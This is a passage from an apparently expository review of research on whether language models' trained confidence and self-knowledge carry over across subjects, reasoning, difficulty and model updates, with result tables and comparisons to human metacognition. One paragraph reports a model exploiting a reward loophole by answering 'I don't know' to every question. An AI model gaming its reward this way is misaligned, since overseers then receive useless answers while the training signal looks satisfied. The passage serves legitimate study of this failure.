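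The second point depends on two separate conversations, which is awkward for the usual training methods. Park and colleagues instead made 32 copies of the model with small random changes to its parameters, scored each copy, and moved the model's parameters towards those of the copies that scored best. They repeated this 750 times.

Type-2 d′ measures discrimination by comparing how often a model says yes on questions it gets right with how often it says yes on questions it gets wrong. A score of zero means that a yes gives no information about whether the model is right. A model that says yes on 69% of the questions it gets right and 31% of those it gets wrong scores about 1. The measure is meant to give no credit for a general habit of saying yes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, for example, said yes 96% of the time and was right 93% of the time. Its yes or no matched whether it was right on 91%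 of the questions, but its d′ was only 0.68.

Training raised d′ in all five small models in the main experiment, to between 0.89 and 1.02. In the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02 and AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.75. Park and colleagues also gave this model a standard form of calibration training, which cut its ECE from 0.73 to 0.02 but raised its AUROC only to 0.64. Most of the drop in ECE must therefore have come from changing the model's overall level of confidence.

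They also saw the loophole in the squared-error reward in another form. When they rewarded a 1.5-billion-parameter model only for correctly saying yes or no to whether its answer was right, it learned to answer "I don't know" to every question. Since that answer was never right, the model could say no every time and earn the reward. With slower training, the model avoided this extreme, but its accuracy still fell from 43% to 36%.

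The researchers first tested whether the models had learned a shortcut tied to the wording of the training questions. They gave the models one prompt, not used in training, that allowed them to reply "I don't know" instead of answering. With training, the share of questions on which the 3-billion-parameter model was right to answer or right to decline rose from 60% to 78%. Training also raised d′ on other sets of factual questions, which is evidence against a shortcut that works only on TriviaQA.

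The second test checked whether the model was relying on cue familiarity. The researchers taught the 1.5-billion-parameter model facts about invented events, so that nothing from its original training could make the subjects familiar. They then used only TriviaQA to train it to report what it knows. On questions about the invented events, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.65, and Park and colleagues conclude that the model was drawing on its internal state rather than on familiar words.

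The paper's other figures make this result much weaker than it looks. After the training, the model answered 51.09% of the questions about invented events correctly, so always saying no when asked whether it knew the answer would have been right 48.91% of the time. Its actual reports were right 48.97% of the time, down from 54% before the self-knowledge training. This is compatible with a d′ of 0.65 only if the model said no to nearly every question, so the d′ must rest on very few yes answers.

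The design also does not rule out another kind of familiarity, in which the model recognises questions from its recent training. The model had studied half of the questions about invented events and could answer about half of them. If these were largely the same questions, recognising a question would have been almost as useful as detecting that it knew the answer.

A model's d′ could also reflect a sense of which questions are hard for every model. One way to test for this is to train a model on another model's record and see whether it does worse, but neither Yax nor Park and their colleagues did this. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* reports such a test with models that answer questions about images. Models trained on their own record learned roughly how accurate they were overall, even on new kinds of task, while those trained on another model's record learned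 that model's overall accuracy. But when picking the harder of two new kinds of task, models trained on their own record were right only 48% to 68% of the time, and those trained on another model's record did just as well.

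## Does training on factual questions carry over to other subjects and to reasoning?

Researchers have been testing whether trained confidence carries over for about as long as they have been training it. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to state its confidence on some kinds of arithmetic and found that it stayed moderately well calibrated on others. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether they knew the answer to a question. This ability carried over partly to new tasks, but the predictions were poorly calibrated there.

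In later experiments, calibration has often carried over better than discrimination. This may be because most untrained models are overconfident, so a model that learns to state lower confidence on one task will usually have a lower ECE on other tasks too, even if its AUROC there doesn't rise.

### From facts to other facts

Training on one set of factual questions usually helps on another. The models that Yax, Park and their colleagues trained became better at judging their answers on topics or question sets they hadn't been trained on. In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2027) measured how much worse the judgments get as new questions become less like the training questions.

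Kale used five open models and nine question sets, three each on factual recall, logic and maths. Kale trained probes to predict, from a model's internal activity before it answered, whether its answer would be right. Some probes learned from answers marked right or wrong. Others learned to match the predictions of a second probe, which had more information because it read the model's activity after it had answered. Kale calls this second method distillation. The table gives the average ECE across the five models for probes trained on 500 examples.

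| Test questions | Probe trained on marked answers | Probe trained by distillation |
|---|---|---|
| From the same question set | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| From another set in the same domain | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| From another domain | 0.60 | 0.56 |

Calibration got somewhat worse on new question sets in the same domain, and transfer within a domain worked best for factual recall. Distillation kept most of its advantage on the new sets when the probes had many examples. With only 25 examples, it helped three of the five models and slightly hurt the other two.

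### From facts to reasoning

The probes failed far more seriously in another domain. Kale balanced the question sets so that the models got between 35% and 65% of the answers right. A probe that ignored the question and always gave 50% would therefore have an ECE of at most 0.15. The probes in the last row did much worse, so they must have given very high or very low confidence to many answers without good reason. Extra training data didn't help. The probes trained on marked answers had an ECE of 0.57 with 25 examples and 0.60 with 500.

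The probes may be partly at fault. A probe fitted to a model's activity on one kind of question can give extreme values when the activity on another kind differs, even if that activity contains good information about whether the model can solve the problem. Kale also averaged the result over all pairs of domains, so the average doesn't show whether going from facts to maths was worse than going from maths to facts.

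In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) trained the confidence that models state in words and tested transfer in each direction separately. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, with questions from TriviaQA, the GSM8K maths word problems, and MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 fields.

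Each model answered every question ten times, and the researchers counted how many of the ten answers matched the most common one. They calculated how often the most common answer was right at each level of agreement, and trained the model to state roughly that figure. For example, if the most common answer was right 35% of the time when eight of the ten answers matched, the target was about 35%. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1-mini, with AUROC first and ECE second.

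| Confidence training | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on GSM8K | Tested on MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75, 0.41 | 0.53, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.61 |
| TriviaQA | 0.83, 0.08 | 0.63, 0.38 | 0.55, 0.20 |
| GSM8K | 0.71, 0.10 | 0.76, 0.04 | 0.62, 0.08 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.78, 0.04 | 0.61, 0.16 | 0.68, 0.05 |

Training on trivia halved the model's ECE on maths problems, but training on maths itself reduced it to about a tenth of that. After the trivia training, AUROC on the maths problems rose from 0.53 to 0.63, which would be a partial gain in discrimination. This AUROC is a rough estimate, though, because the training also cut accuracy on these problems from 21% to 6%, leaving only about 60 right answers out of 1,000. Trivia training didn't improve Llama's AUROC on the maths problems, which went from 0.62 to 0.60, and its ECE fell only from 0.66 to 0.51.

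The trivia-trained models may have stated the sort of confidence that suits trivia, whatever the question was. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, a rough calculation puts average confidence on the maths problems at about 44% for GPT-4.1-mini and about 78% for Llama. These figures are much closer to the models' accuracy on trivia (50% and 64%) than to their accuracy on maths (6% and 27%).

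This was a limited test of reasoning, though. The models probably calculated their answers without writing out their steps, since they had to reply in a fixed format with a whole number and a confidence, and GPT-4.1-mini got only 46% of the full set of maths problems right.

*Confidence is Not Universal* (2026) reports the clearest failure of transfer from factual questions to reasoning. It divides tasks into those that require reasoning and those that involve retrieving or copying information. Confidence training carried over within each group. Among reasoning tasks, it often improved calibration without reducing accuracy, and the models began to check their own work and to vary the length of their reasoning with their confidence. But training on retrieval tasks did not carry over to reasoning tasks, and training on one group and testing on the other made both calibration and accuracy worse.

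The proposed explanation is that confidence means different things in the two families. A model asked to find last year's sales in a long company report and calculate how much they grew may be sure it found the right figures but unsure of its calculation, or the reverse. If it has learned to report only a single number, it cannot separate these doubts. The researchers therefore had models treat uncertainty about the reasoning separately from uncertainty about where the evidence is. This restored transfer between the families and needed only supervised training.

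That remedy is promising, but the retrieval tasks differ slightly from attribute lookups. A model can be unsure where the evidence is when it has a text to search. When it recalls a footballer's birthplace from memory, it has no text to search, so a signal of whether it has found the right passage may not help.

The evidence in *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) has a similar gap. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, where the model again has passages to search, and then tested it on maths. The results below are for Damani's squared-error reward.

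| Test set | Accuracy before and after | AUROC before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73%, 66% | 0.52, 0.57 | 0.22, 0.08 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 45%, 33% | 0.58, 0.55 | 0.51, 0.28 |

Calibration improved on both sets, but discrimination hardly changed and accuracy fell. The trained model had little discrimination to carry over, since its AUROC on HotpotQA itself was only 0.57. A model that had learned to tell its right answers from its wrong ones on HotpotQA might have done better on maths.

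### From reasoning to facts

Maths problems are convenient for reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers. Several apparent successes therefore involve transfer from reasoning to facts. An overseer who has tested a model thoroughly on facts such as birthplaces needs transfer from facts to reasoning.

Lee and Lee also trained models on 30,000 maths problems from Big-Math and tested them on three sets of factual questions, TriviaQA, SimpleQA and NQ-Open. The NQ-Open questions are ones that people had typed into Google. With Damani's reward, Qwen2.5-7B's average ECE on the three sets fell from 0.56 to 0.23.

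A model with no self-knowledge could have done about as well, even though this looks like successful transfer. The table compares the trained model's ECE with the ECE it would have had if it had given the same answers but always stated 65% confidence.

| Test set | Accuracy | Trained model's ECE | ECE if it always stated 65% | Trained model's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Math | 66% | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
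| GSM8K | 90% | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| TriviaQA | 60% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| NQ-Open | 49% | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| SimpleQA | 12% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

ECE is almost the same in both columns, and AUROC on the factual sets is close to chance. The model had probably learned to state a confidence near 65% on nearly every question. It looks well calibrated on TriviaQA because it happens to get 60% of those questions right, but badly calibrated on SimpleQA, where it gets only 12% right. In the study by Finlay and colleagues, the model that stated nearly the same confidence every time failed on SimpleQA in much the same way.

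Two of the models Lee and Lee trained did learn to discriminate on maths. The next table gives AUROC before and after training on Big-Math with Damani's reward. The figures for facts are averages over the three factual sets.

| Model | Big-Math before | Big-Math after | Facts before | Facts after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
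| Llama-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.66 |

Qwen3-8B improved greatly on maths and not at all on facts. Llama-8B improved by 0.15 on maths and 0.01 on facts. Average ECE on the factual questions fell from 0.44 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.56 to 0.35 for Llama-8B. On the new questions, the models' overall level of confidence improved more than their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, as with trivia and maths in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues.

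The reward may still have helped by preventing damage. When Lee and Lee trained Qwen3-8B on the same problems and rewarded only right answers, its AUROC on the factual questions fell from 0.70 to 0.57 and its ECE rose from 0.44 to 0.61. Developers train models on maths anyway, so a reward that keeps this training from damaging a model's existing self-knowledge is useful. Another method, Behavioral Calibration, which combines the confidence a model states throughout its reasoning, protected that self-knowledge less well, with an AUROC of 0.63 and an ECE of 0.41.

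Lee and Lee's own method did best. The model states how confident it is in its reasoning and, separately, in its answer. The method starts with Damani's reward, then deducts 0.4 times the squared difference between the two confidences if the answer is right, or 0.15 times the square of the confidence in the reasoning if the answer is wrong. Qwen3-8B's AUROC on the factual questions rose to 0.73 and its ECE fell to 0.23.

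The extra deductions also encourage slightly low confidence. A model with an even chance of being right gets the highest average score by stating about 47% confidence in its answer and 34% in its reasoning. Understating confidence by a few points improves ECE on any set where the model is overconfident, so this may account for part of the ECE improvement. It can't account for the gain in AUROC, but that gain was small.

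Lee and Lee tested how much the trained Qwen2.5-7B's calibration depended on matching confidence to individual answers by randomly shuffling its confidence figures among its answers. On six sets of questions outside maths, the average ECE was 0.16 before shuffling and 0.19 after it, compared with 0.49 for the untrained model. They correctly conclude that a flatter spread of confidence can't explain the whole improvement. But about nine tenths of the improvement remained after shuffling, so that part didn't depend on which answers received which figures.

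Even if training on maths carried over fully to facts, that would not show that training on facts works for maths. A model trained on maths problems may learn to notice signs of error in its own working, such as two attempts that give different results. Similar signs can appear with facts, as when the model wavers between two possible birthplaces. A model trained on factual questions can do well by recognising names, but an unfamiliar proof has no equivalent cue. Transfer is therefore plausibly easier from reasoning to facts than from facts to reasoning.

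Steyvers and colleagues' results for models trained on a single source of questions support this for calibration. GPT-4.1-mini had an ECE of 0.10 on trivia after training on maths, but 0.38 on maths after training on trivia. For Llama, the figures were 0.19 and 0.51. The maths-trained GPT-4.1-mini also seems to have adjusted to the easier questions. It correctly answered about 21% of the maths problems and 51% of the trivia questions, and an ECE of 0.10 on trivia means its average confidence there was at least 41%.

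Maths training didn't reliably make the models better at telling their right trivia answers from their wrong ones. AUROC, which measures this ability, fell from 0.75 to 0.71 in GPT-4.1-mini and rose from 0.73 to 0.74 in Llama.

### From mixed training to new subjects

Training on several kinds of question might give a broader skill than training on one. Steyvers and colleagues trained each model on trivia, maths and MMLU-Pro together, then tested it on three new sets: LegalBench (legal reasoning), MetaMedQA (medical cases) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). The accuracy column shows the models' accuracy before training, which changed little afterwards.

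| Model and test set | Accuracy | AUROC before and after | ECE before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini, LegalBench | 58% | 0.58, 0.63 | 0.33, 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, MetaMedQA | 69% | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.23, 0.18 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, TruthfulQA | 81% | 0.67, 0.73 | 0.10, 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, LegalBench | 56% | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.34, 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MetaMedQA | 62% | 0.54, 0.71 | 0.27, 0.09 |
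| Llama-3.1-70B, TruthfulQA | 80% | 0.66, 0.67 | 0.08, 0.18 |

AUROC rose in all six cases, which is better evidence of transfer than any result from a single source. But most of the gains were small. GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC rose by an average of 0.05 on the new sets, compared with 0.17 when the researchers trained and tested it on the same source.

Calibration improved on law and medicine but got worse on TruthfulQA in both models, probably because of how the researchers chose the training questions. The models gave the same answer all ten times to a large share of the original questions. The researchers dropped many of these to get a more even spread, which left a much harder set. GPT-4.1-mini got only 21% of the maths problems right, 30% of MMLU-Pro and 49% of the trivia. A model that learns its confidence from such questions may be too cautious on TruthfulQA, where it is right about 80%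 of the time. The results fit this explanation, since both models improved most on LegalBench, where they were least accurate, and got worse only on TruthfulQA, where they were most accurate.

Calibration on a new subject is also difficult because the gap between a model's level of agreement among its answers and its accuracy varies by subject. On the full sets of questions, this gap averaged 0.29 for GPT-4.1-mini on MMLU-Pro but only 0.08 on TriviaQA. Steyvers and colleagues also trained the model to state its raw level of agreement, without using an answer key to convert it into a success rate. On new questions from the training sources, its AUROC was about the same as with the conversion, but its ECE was 0.27 higher on average. So the model could learn to rank its answers from its own consistency alone, but good calibration depended on marked answers, and on a new subject the model has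 only the conversion it learned from the old ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also tested whether training transfers between stating confidence and choosing which of two questions the model is more likely to answer correctly. If the model uses one internal estimate of its chance of success for both tasks, training on either should improve the other. But training GPT-4.1-mini to state confidence did not make it better at choosing between questions on the new subjects, and training it to choose lowered the AUROC of its stated confidence by 0.02.

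They interpret this as evidence that the two skills are separate routines. The timing of the two judgments may also matter. The model chose between the questions before answering either, but stated a numerical confidence after giving its answer. A skill that relies on already having an answer would not help with the earlier choice.

Compared with training on stated confidence alone, training on both tasks together raised GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on the three new sets by 0.03 on average and lowered its ECE by 0.04. The model also became better at choosing between questions. Llama's stated confidence improved by similar amounts on average, but Llama was worse at choosing than when it had trained only on choosing. Neither model regained its original calibration on TruthfulQA, where GPT-4.1-mini's ECE was 0.13, up from 0.10 originally, and Llama's stayed at 0.18.

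The mixture of tasks may not have caused the gains, because adding a second task also gave the models more training examples. A comparison that kept the total number of examples fixed would separate the two explanations.

### From one version of a model to the next

Developers often train a model further after release to add new knowledge, and confidence training done on the old version may not suit the new one, even if an overseer keeps asking the same kinds of question. Fu and colleagues tested this by teaching Qwen2.5-7B the answers to 5,000 TriviaQA questions and then asking it whether it could answer 1,000 others.

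Ordinary training on the new facts raised accuracy on the studied questions from 68% to 87% but lowered it on the others from 67% to 55%. The AUROC of the model's yes-or-no judgments on those other questions fell from 0.69 to 0.52. Other confidence measures did little better, with an AUROC of 0.54 for the probability of the answer's words and 0.57 for agreement in meaning among several answers.

Earlier confidence training was only partly effective after the model was updated. EliCal, a published add-on that trains a model to report calibrated confidence, had an AUROC of 0.81 with the original model but 0.64 with the updated one. The add-on also changes how well the model answers, so the two scores aren't perfectly comparable, but the drop is large.

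One possible reason is that factual knowledge and judgments about it depend on different parts of the network. Fu and colleagues found that training on facts mainly changed the model's early and middle layers, while training on yes-or-no judgments mainly changed the late ones. Further training on facts could therefore alter the signals that reach the late layers without adjusting those layers to match. In seven models, retraining the judgment after an update raised its AUROC above the pre-update level, so the damage wasn't permanent.

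Fu and colleagues then designed a method to keep the two aligned. It first teaches facts by letting the model write its own answer and correcting only the wrong part. It saves several versions of the model during this training and trains a single judge on all of them. The judge is a set of parameter changes that helps the model say whether it can answer. As in the study by Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, using several versions keeps the judge from succeeding just by learning which questions are hard.

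After the gentler training on facts, the AUROC on the 1,000 other questions was 0.60. The judge raised it to 0.77, and a final round of reinforcement learning to 0.81. That final score is no better than EliCal's on the original model, so the method mainly recovers what an update would otherwise lose. The final model still said it could answer 43% of the questions it got wrong.

The most direct test of whether a judge goes out of date used three updates in a row, each with a new batch of facts. The researchers trained one judge only after the first update and retrained another after every update.

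| Update | Accuracy on the other questions | AUROC of the judge left alone | AUROC of the retrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 65.9% | 0.798 | 0.798 |
| Second | 64.4% | 0.776 | 0.800 |
| Third | 66.1% | 0.754 | 0.797 |

Every test used the same 1,000 questions, and the model's accuracy on them barely changed, so harder questions can't explain the decline. The total drop of 0.044 is also well above the roughly 0.009 by which repeated runs of the method typically differ. The loss is still modest, and the old judge remained much better than guessing. The retrained judge kept its AUROC and made fewer false predictions that the model could answer correctly in the later rounds, but retraining requires marked answers after every update.

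A judge can also become misleading before its AUROC falls. In a smaller experiment, Fu and colleagues tested one fixed judge at successive stages of the model's training on new facts. Its AUROC stayed above 0.80 throughout, but its errors changed. Early on, it more often output "no" for questions the model could answer, while later it more often output "yes" for questions outside the studied set that the model got wrong. An overseer who accepted every answer marked "yes" would therefore have let more errors through as the model learned more.

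The method doesn't work on every model. In two older Llama 2 models, judgment training left AUROC at 0.50, which is chance level, although the models did learn new answers. Fu and colleagues tested only short factual questions, so we don't know how quickly a judge goes out of date when further training teaches a model to write code or prove theorems.

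## What changes when questions are harder or the answer must be worked out?

Most transfer experiments change several things about the questions at once. To separate the effects of these changes, other researchers have varied only the difficulty, or asked for confidence before and after someone works on the same problem.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

People are usually too sure of their answers. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) describe typical results from earlier quiz experiments. When people stated 70% confidence, they were right about 60% of the time, and when they stated 90%, they were right about 75%. Answers they called certain were wrong about 20% of the time, though people were willing to bet money on them.

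In 1977, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff reported that people were overconfident on sets of questions where they got fewer than about 75% right, and underconfident on easier sets. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect.

The hard-easy effect appears whenever confidence falls by less than accuracy does, so explaining it doesn't require a special bias. Suppose someone gets 90% of an easy set right and 50% of a hard one, and their average confidence falls from 85% to 65%. They have noticed that the second set is harder, but they are 5 points underconfident on the easy set and 15 points overconfident on the hard one. In *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, Merkle (2009) derived the exact conditions for the effect mathematically and concluded that judges of all types show it in almost all realistic cases.

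Chance can also produce the effect even when everyone is perfectly calibrated. Suppose ten people answer each question in a quiz, and each person has a 70% chance of being right and states 70% confidence. Some questions will still get more right answers than others by luck. If a researcher calls a question hard when six or fewer people got it right, and easy when eight or more did, accuracy will average about 54% on the "hard" questions and 85% on the "easy" ones. People will then seem 16 points overconfident on the hard questions and 15 points underconfident on the easy ones. Some psychologists have argued that the effect almost disappears once researchers correct for problems like this.

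An overseer should care which explanation is right. If the apparent overconfidence comes from lucky sorting, it does no harm, because it would vanish if people answered new questions of the same kind. But if confidence really falls more slowly than accuracy, an overseer who accepts every answer above a set level of confidence will let through more errors on hard questions.

People's confidence also depends on the questions they have just answered. The Psychonomic Society's *I know this guy. But wait, what was his name?* describes an experiment in which people were more confident on medium questions when the test began with hard questions than when it began with easy ones. People seem to form an expectation from the first questions of how readily answers should come to mind. Someone who moves from easy questions to harder ones may therefore become more cautious, which would offset some of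 the hard-easy effect.

### The same pattern in language models

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on logic problems from a law school admission test, where they got 59% right. All but the smallest were underconfident on school science questions and reading comprehension.

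Those sets of questions differ in more than difficulty, so the researchers designed a test called LifeEval that changes the difficulty and little else. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and estimates the chance that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. US government life tables provide the actual chance for any guess. Because the researchers set the difficulty in advance, luck in sorting questions by difficulty can't explain the results.

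With a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2%, but their actual chance of being right was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, their confidence was 80.5% and the actual chance was 92.0%. The actual chance fell by 82 points between the easiest and hardest margins, while confidence fell by only 46.

The models differed greatly in how fast their overconfidence rose as the best achievable chance of being right fell. Michael and colleagues calculated this slope for each model. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls as much as the achievable chance does, and a slope of about 1 means that confidence hardly changes.

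| Model | Average chance of being right | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 53.0% | 0.267 | 0.996 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.3% | 0.124 | 0.782 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.053 |
| Average of six chat models | 52.8% | 0.150 | 0.732 |
| Average of five reasoning models | 54.2% | 0.037 | 0.168 |

Reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, guessed ages only slightly better than the chat models but were far better at judging how likely their guesses were to be right. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek built its chat model V3 and its reasoning model R1 on the same base model. Both groups also received prompts to reason step by step, so the difference probably comes from the reasoning models' extra training or the longer reasoning it produces.

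This is encouraging, but the difficulty is unusually easy to see in LifeEval because the question states that the guess has to be, say, within one year. By contrast, a mathematical argument with a subtle gap looks much like a sound one. The models may also have seen the life tables in training.

Obscure facts can make questions harder in a less visible way. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to state their confidence before answering three sets of questions. The first set was trivia in English, the second was the same trivia translated into the Indian language Marathi, and the third was 201 new questions that native speakers had written from local Marathi news.

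| Questions | GPT-5.4, ECE | Claude Sonnet 4.6, ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia in English | 0.195 | 0.071 |
| Trivia translated into Marathi | 0.205 | 0.122 |
| Local questions in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.378 |

Translation made fairly little difference, but calibration was much worse on the local questions. AUROC on them was also close to chance, at 0.52 for GPT-5.4 and 0.56 for Claude. Kale acknowledges that the local questions differed from the trivia in other ways, so obscurity may not be the only cause. Still, even though every question tested recall, good calibration on well-known facts didn't ensure good calibration on lesser-known ones.

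*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in overconfidence. It compared models with different kinds of weakness. Some were smaller, some had partly degraded memory, some had to cut their reasoning short, and some answered from evidence that the researchers supplied. Partial or outdated memories caused much more overconfidence than complete ignorance did, and more than reasoning from the supplied evidence.

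Koriat's accessibility model would predict this. A language model that has learned a footballer's former club has an outdated answer ready, while one that has never encountered the player has no basis for confidence. An overseer therefore can't correct for difficulty just by subtracting a fixed amount of confidence for each fall in accuracy, because the right correction also depends on why the answers are wrong.

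### How people judge an answer they have worked out

When a question takes reasoning, people can't tell whether they know the answer just by noticing whether one comes to mind, because the first answer may come at once and be wrong. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, many people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

The psychologist Valerie Thompson and colleagues studied what makes people stop at their first answer. They asked people to give that answer and rate how right it felt, then gave them time to reconsider. *Rethinking fast and slow* describes how people spent less time reconsidering when this feeling of rightness was stronger. The feeling was also stronger for answers that came quickly.

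Response time includes both thinking of the answer and entering it, and either could affect the feeling of rightness. In *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023) separated the two by changing how long people took to enter their responses. In two experiments, they found no evidence that this affected either the feeling or how much people reconsidered their answers. The feeling therefore probably depends on how quickly the answer comes to mind, much as the feeling of knowing does for facts.

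On longer problems, people also have to decide when to stop working. Rakefet Ackerman proposed in 2014 that they accept less certainty as time passes. In Ackerman's experiments, people grew more confident as they worked on a problem, yet they ended up less confident in answers that had taken longer. If they always stopped at the same level of confidence, they should be about equally confident in quick and slow answers. Someone might instead require 90% confidence in the first minute but accept 60% after five. This does no harm if they report the 60%, but an overseer who sees only the finished answer can't tell that the standard has dropped.

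People can also misjudge whether they could explain something at all. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiment:

1. People learned to use a seven-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as zippers and can openers.
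3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of how four of them work.
4. They answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again.

People rated their own understanding lower after trying to explain. The drop was larger for mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. One possible reason, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts make it do that.

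This is some of the most direct evidence in people that good self-knowledge about facts may not extend to explanations. However, a rating of understanding isn't a stated chance of being right, and people may have raised their standard for "deep" understanding after reading the expert's account. The experiment also suggests that trying to produce the explanation can help, because it gave people evidence about their understanding that they didn't have, or hadn't used, beforehand.

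### When a model can foresee its own answers

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer a theory of why something similar might happen in language models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, they argue that a model will be calibrated without special training if it can predict, from the question alone, how its answers would be distributed. Step-by-step reasoning can make this prediction impossible.

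The theory covers confidence measured from repeated answers, not confidence the model states in words. Researchers ask a model the same question 50 times and group the replies by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The share of replies in the largest group is the model's confidence in that answer. On questions where the largest group holds 70% of the replies, the model is calibrated if that group's answer is right 70% of the time. The researchers call this semantic calibration.

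The argument starts with how developers train a base model, meaning one that has learned only to predict the next word of existing text. The training penalty is smaller when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually follow. Suppose a model gives 70% to its favourite answer on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. Counting only whether the favourite answer is right, its average penalty is

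−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

If the model gave that answer a 60% probability instead, the penalty would fall to about 0.673. Training rewards such improvements, so a well-trained model should have few easy ones left. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model has perfect semantic calibration exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty.

However, a model can make the adjustment only if it can identify which questions need it. A model writes one word at a time, so to make an answer of "Paris" less likely, it has to change the probabilities of its words from the beginning of the reply, before it has finished answering. This is easy for the capital of France. But a solution to a hard maths problem might begin with "Let x be the number of", when the model can't yet predict what answer it will reach, let alone how often it would reach the same one. To make the adjustment,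 it has to predict how its own answers would be spread, but not which answer is correct.

Other parts of the theory are less secure. The researchers prove that the adjustment is simple to carry out if the model can predict its answers, but not that training will always find it. They instead assume that training makes every easy improvement, which is plausible and has some theoretical support.

If the theory is right, base models should be calibrated when they answer directly. There is no reason to expect this after reinforcement learning, which doesn't use the same penalty, or when a model reasons step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues tested these predictions more than 650 times, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions.

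Nearly all the base models, even the smallest, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. This was true for maths as well as facts, so maths itself did not cause poor calibration. Many models trained further as chatbots were overconfident. In one family, a base model and a version trained on example replies were fairly well calibrated, but a version trained to prefer some replies over others was not.

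Step-by-step reasoning made the base models underconfident on maths. Suppose a model attempts every problem 50 times, and on each problem 30 attempts reach the right answer while the other 20 reach different wrong answers. The most common answer is then right 100% of the time, but the measured confidence, which is the share of attempts that gave that answer, is always 60%.

An overseer might not mind this kind of miscalibration. In the example, any one attempt has a 60% chance of being right, so 60% is a good figure for someone who will see only one attempt. It is too low only for someone who takes the most common of the 50 answers. The chatbots' overconfidence after reasoning about competition-level maths is more worrying.

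The researchers tested the theory most directly by checking whether models that could better foresee their own answers were also better calibrated. They gave Qwen2.5 base models of five sizes a small add-on and trained it to predict, from each grade-school maths problem alone, the spread of answers the model would give. Models whose answers the add-on predicted more accurately were better calibrated. The add-on's predictions can be scored without an answer key, because they are compared only with the model's own answers. But the test covered one family of models and one set of problems, and a correlation can't show that the lack of foresight caused the poor calibration.

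The theory helps explain why good calibration on facts may not extend to long reasoning. It also implies that chatbots can lose that calibration even on facts, which fits the gap between agreement and accuracy that Steyvers and colleagues found. The theory also does not guarantee calibration on questions unlike the training text as a whole, and the researchers give common misconceptions as an example. Koriat's deceptive questions misled people in much the same way.

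### Confidence before and after reasoning

A model that can't foresee its answer might still judge it well after working it out. In principle, seeing the work can't make its estimates worse, because it could repeat its earlier estimate if the work revealed nothing. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems, and half its solutions are neat and half are messy. The neat ones are right 90% of the time and the messy ones 30%. Before starting, the best it can do is state 60% every time, for an average squared error of 0.24. Afterwards, it can state 90% for neat solutions and 30% for messy ones, which lowers the error to 0.15.

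Fu and colleagues measured how much seeing its own reasoning helps a model judge whether it can solve a problem. Qwen2.5-7B first worked through 440 competition maths problems. The researchers then gave it each problem again, with none, some or all of its earlier reasoning, and asked whether it could solve the problem correctly. As before, they took its confidence from the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

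| Reasoning shown | AUROC | Average confidence when right minus when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| First 25% | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| First 50% | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| First 75% | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| All | 0.91 | 0.32 |

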